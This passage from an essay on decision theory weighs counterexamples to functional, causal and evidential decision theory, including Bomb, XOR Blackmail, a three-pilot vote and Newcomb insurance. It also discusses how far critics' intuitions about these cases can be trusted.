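There are good reasons to distrust the reaction to Bomb. Nobody has experience with a risk of one in a trillion trillion, so readers may treat it like an ordinary small risk. They can easily imagine someone burning to death, but not the vast number of cases in which a person saves $100. Bomb is also far from the realistic cases Neal recommends, since nobody could build such an accurate predictor today.

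Our habits may also mislead us. People who give in to threats or fail to return favors often suffer for it later, so most people learn to resist threats and return favors. These habits may make refusing seem sensible in Schwarz's blackmail case, even though the victim will never face another blackmailer. But this counts against FDT's recommendation to refuse, not against the critics' view that she should pay.

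In a comment to Schwarz, D, the reader who suggested the case of Alice and Fred, similarly says that one-boxing feels right partly because the problem resembles children's stories in which greedy people lose a large gift. Neal also thinks that EDT's reasoning about voting looks better when it agrees with our moral intuitions. Suppose that a conscientious woman supports the liberal candidate, while most conscientious people support the conservative. By EDT, voting would be bad news for her, because it suggests that other conscientious people will vote too. Neal finds this reason for staying at home bizarre.

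Critics have good reason to trust their reaction to the case of Alice and Fred, because it involves only $9, nobody gets hurt, and it doesn't depend on a tiny probability. A habit of returning favors would also make Fred more inclined to give the money back. Yet it still seems odd for him to do so on the grounds that he would otherwise have received less on Monday, when he already knows he received $20. Many people would probably still object to FDT's recommendation in Bomb if a $1,000 fine replaced the bomb.

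Defenders have offered another explanation of the critics' reaction. The LessWrong user dxu thinks Schwarz naively assumes that the blackmail victim is real, when she might be only hypothetical. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. dxu's explanation is less convincing than the one about vivid harm, because it will persuade only someone who already thinks a real victim should choose as if she might be hypothetical.

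Critics find some of FDT's recommendations worse than others. Schwarz called it "insane" to cooperate with a psychological twin, and has since retracted the word, though he still thinks defecting is right. FDT's defenders therefore have less to explain away in that case than in Bomb.

### Counterexamples to every theory

CDT and EDT have counterexamples too, and in each of the following cases a different theory disagrees with the other two. (EDT recommends Right in Bomb only if the agent is certain enough of what she sees.)

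| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death on Olympus | Go to a city | Climb | Climb |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Bomb | Take Right | Take Right | Take Left |

Someone who finds the majority recommendation obvious in all three cases can't fully accept any of the theories. Counting counterexamples won't help her choose, because philosophers can easily invent more. She has to consider how confident she is in each verdict and whether a theory's supporters can explain why the verdict seems compelling.

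Supporters of CDT and EDT often deny that their theories have real counterexamples. Schwarz objects to the suggestion that everybody agrees both theories are faulty. He accepts no counterexample to CDT and suspects that Ahmed accepts none to EDT. Ahmed and Huw Price argue that the medical cases against EDT would have to be very unusual to work as critics intend.

But in 2022, Schwarz described a case that he found puzzling for CDT. Three pilots decide by majority vote whether to continue a flight or divert it. They have the same data and reason in the same way, unless a rare fault affects one of them, in which case it would be better to divert. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which probably means something has gone wrong. CDT therefore seems to imply that each pilot should vote to divert, so the plane diverts even when nothing is wrong. Schwarz finds it intuitive that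 they should vote to continue, as EDT implies. He also notes that this case, unlike most problems of its kind, would be fairly easy to set up.

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, which Neal analyzes, raises a different difficulty. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing but before opening the opaque box, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If he is right more than 75 percent of the time, both CDT and EDT tell her to bet that he was right.

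Suppose she takes one box and makes this bet. She gains $125 if he predicted one-boxing and loses $75 otherwise. If she had taken both boxes and bet that he was wrong, she would have gained $175 or lost $25, which is $50 better either way. Ahmed concludes that "You could have done better" is no reason to prefer CDT to EDT. Neal replies that no realistic predictor could be accurate enough, because CDT followers who planned both choices together would keep changing their minds until their decision was effectively random. The complaint that she could have done better is also weaker here than in Bomb, since the agent makes two separate choices and has a good reason for the bet when she makes it.

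It can be reasonable to accept a theory despite some counterexamples if its rivals face worse ones, or if there is a good explanation of why the intuitions behind them are mistaken. Neal offers such an explanation for the intuition that favors one-boxing, using Shafir and Tversky's idea of "quasi-magical thinking". When people are uncertain, they may act as if they could influence something already settled, even though they don't believe they can. Defenders of FDT can explain the reaction to Bomb by appealing to its tiny probabilities and vivid harm, but this doesn't help much with Fred's $9.

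Schwarz thinks a counterintuitive theory needs better arguments than an intuitive one. That seems fair, and this standard is especially hard for FDT to meet because the theory is incomplete. Philosophers have spent decades working out what CDT and EDT recommend, so people who accept either theory have a fairly good idea of which unattractive verdicts it gives. Without a full account of subjunctive dependence, someone who accepts FDT despite Bomb can't yet tell what other verdicts she may have to accept.
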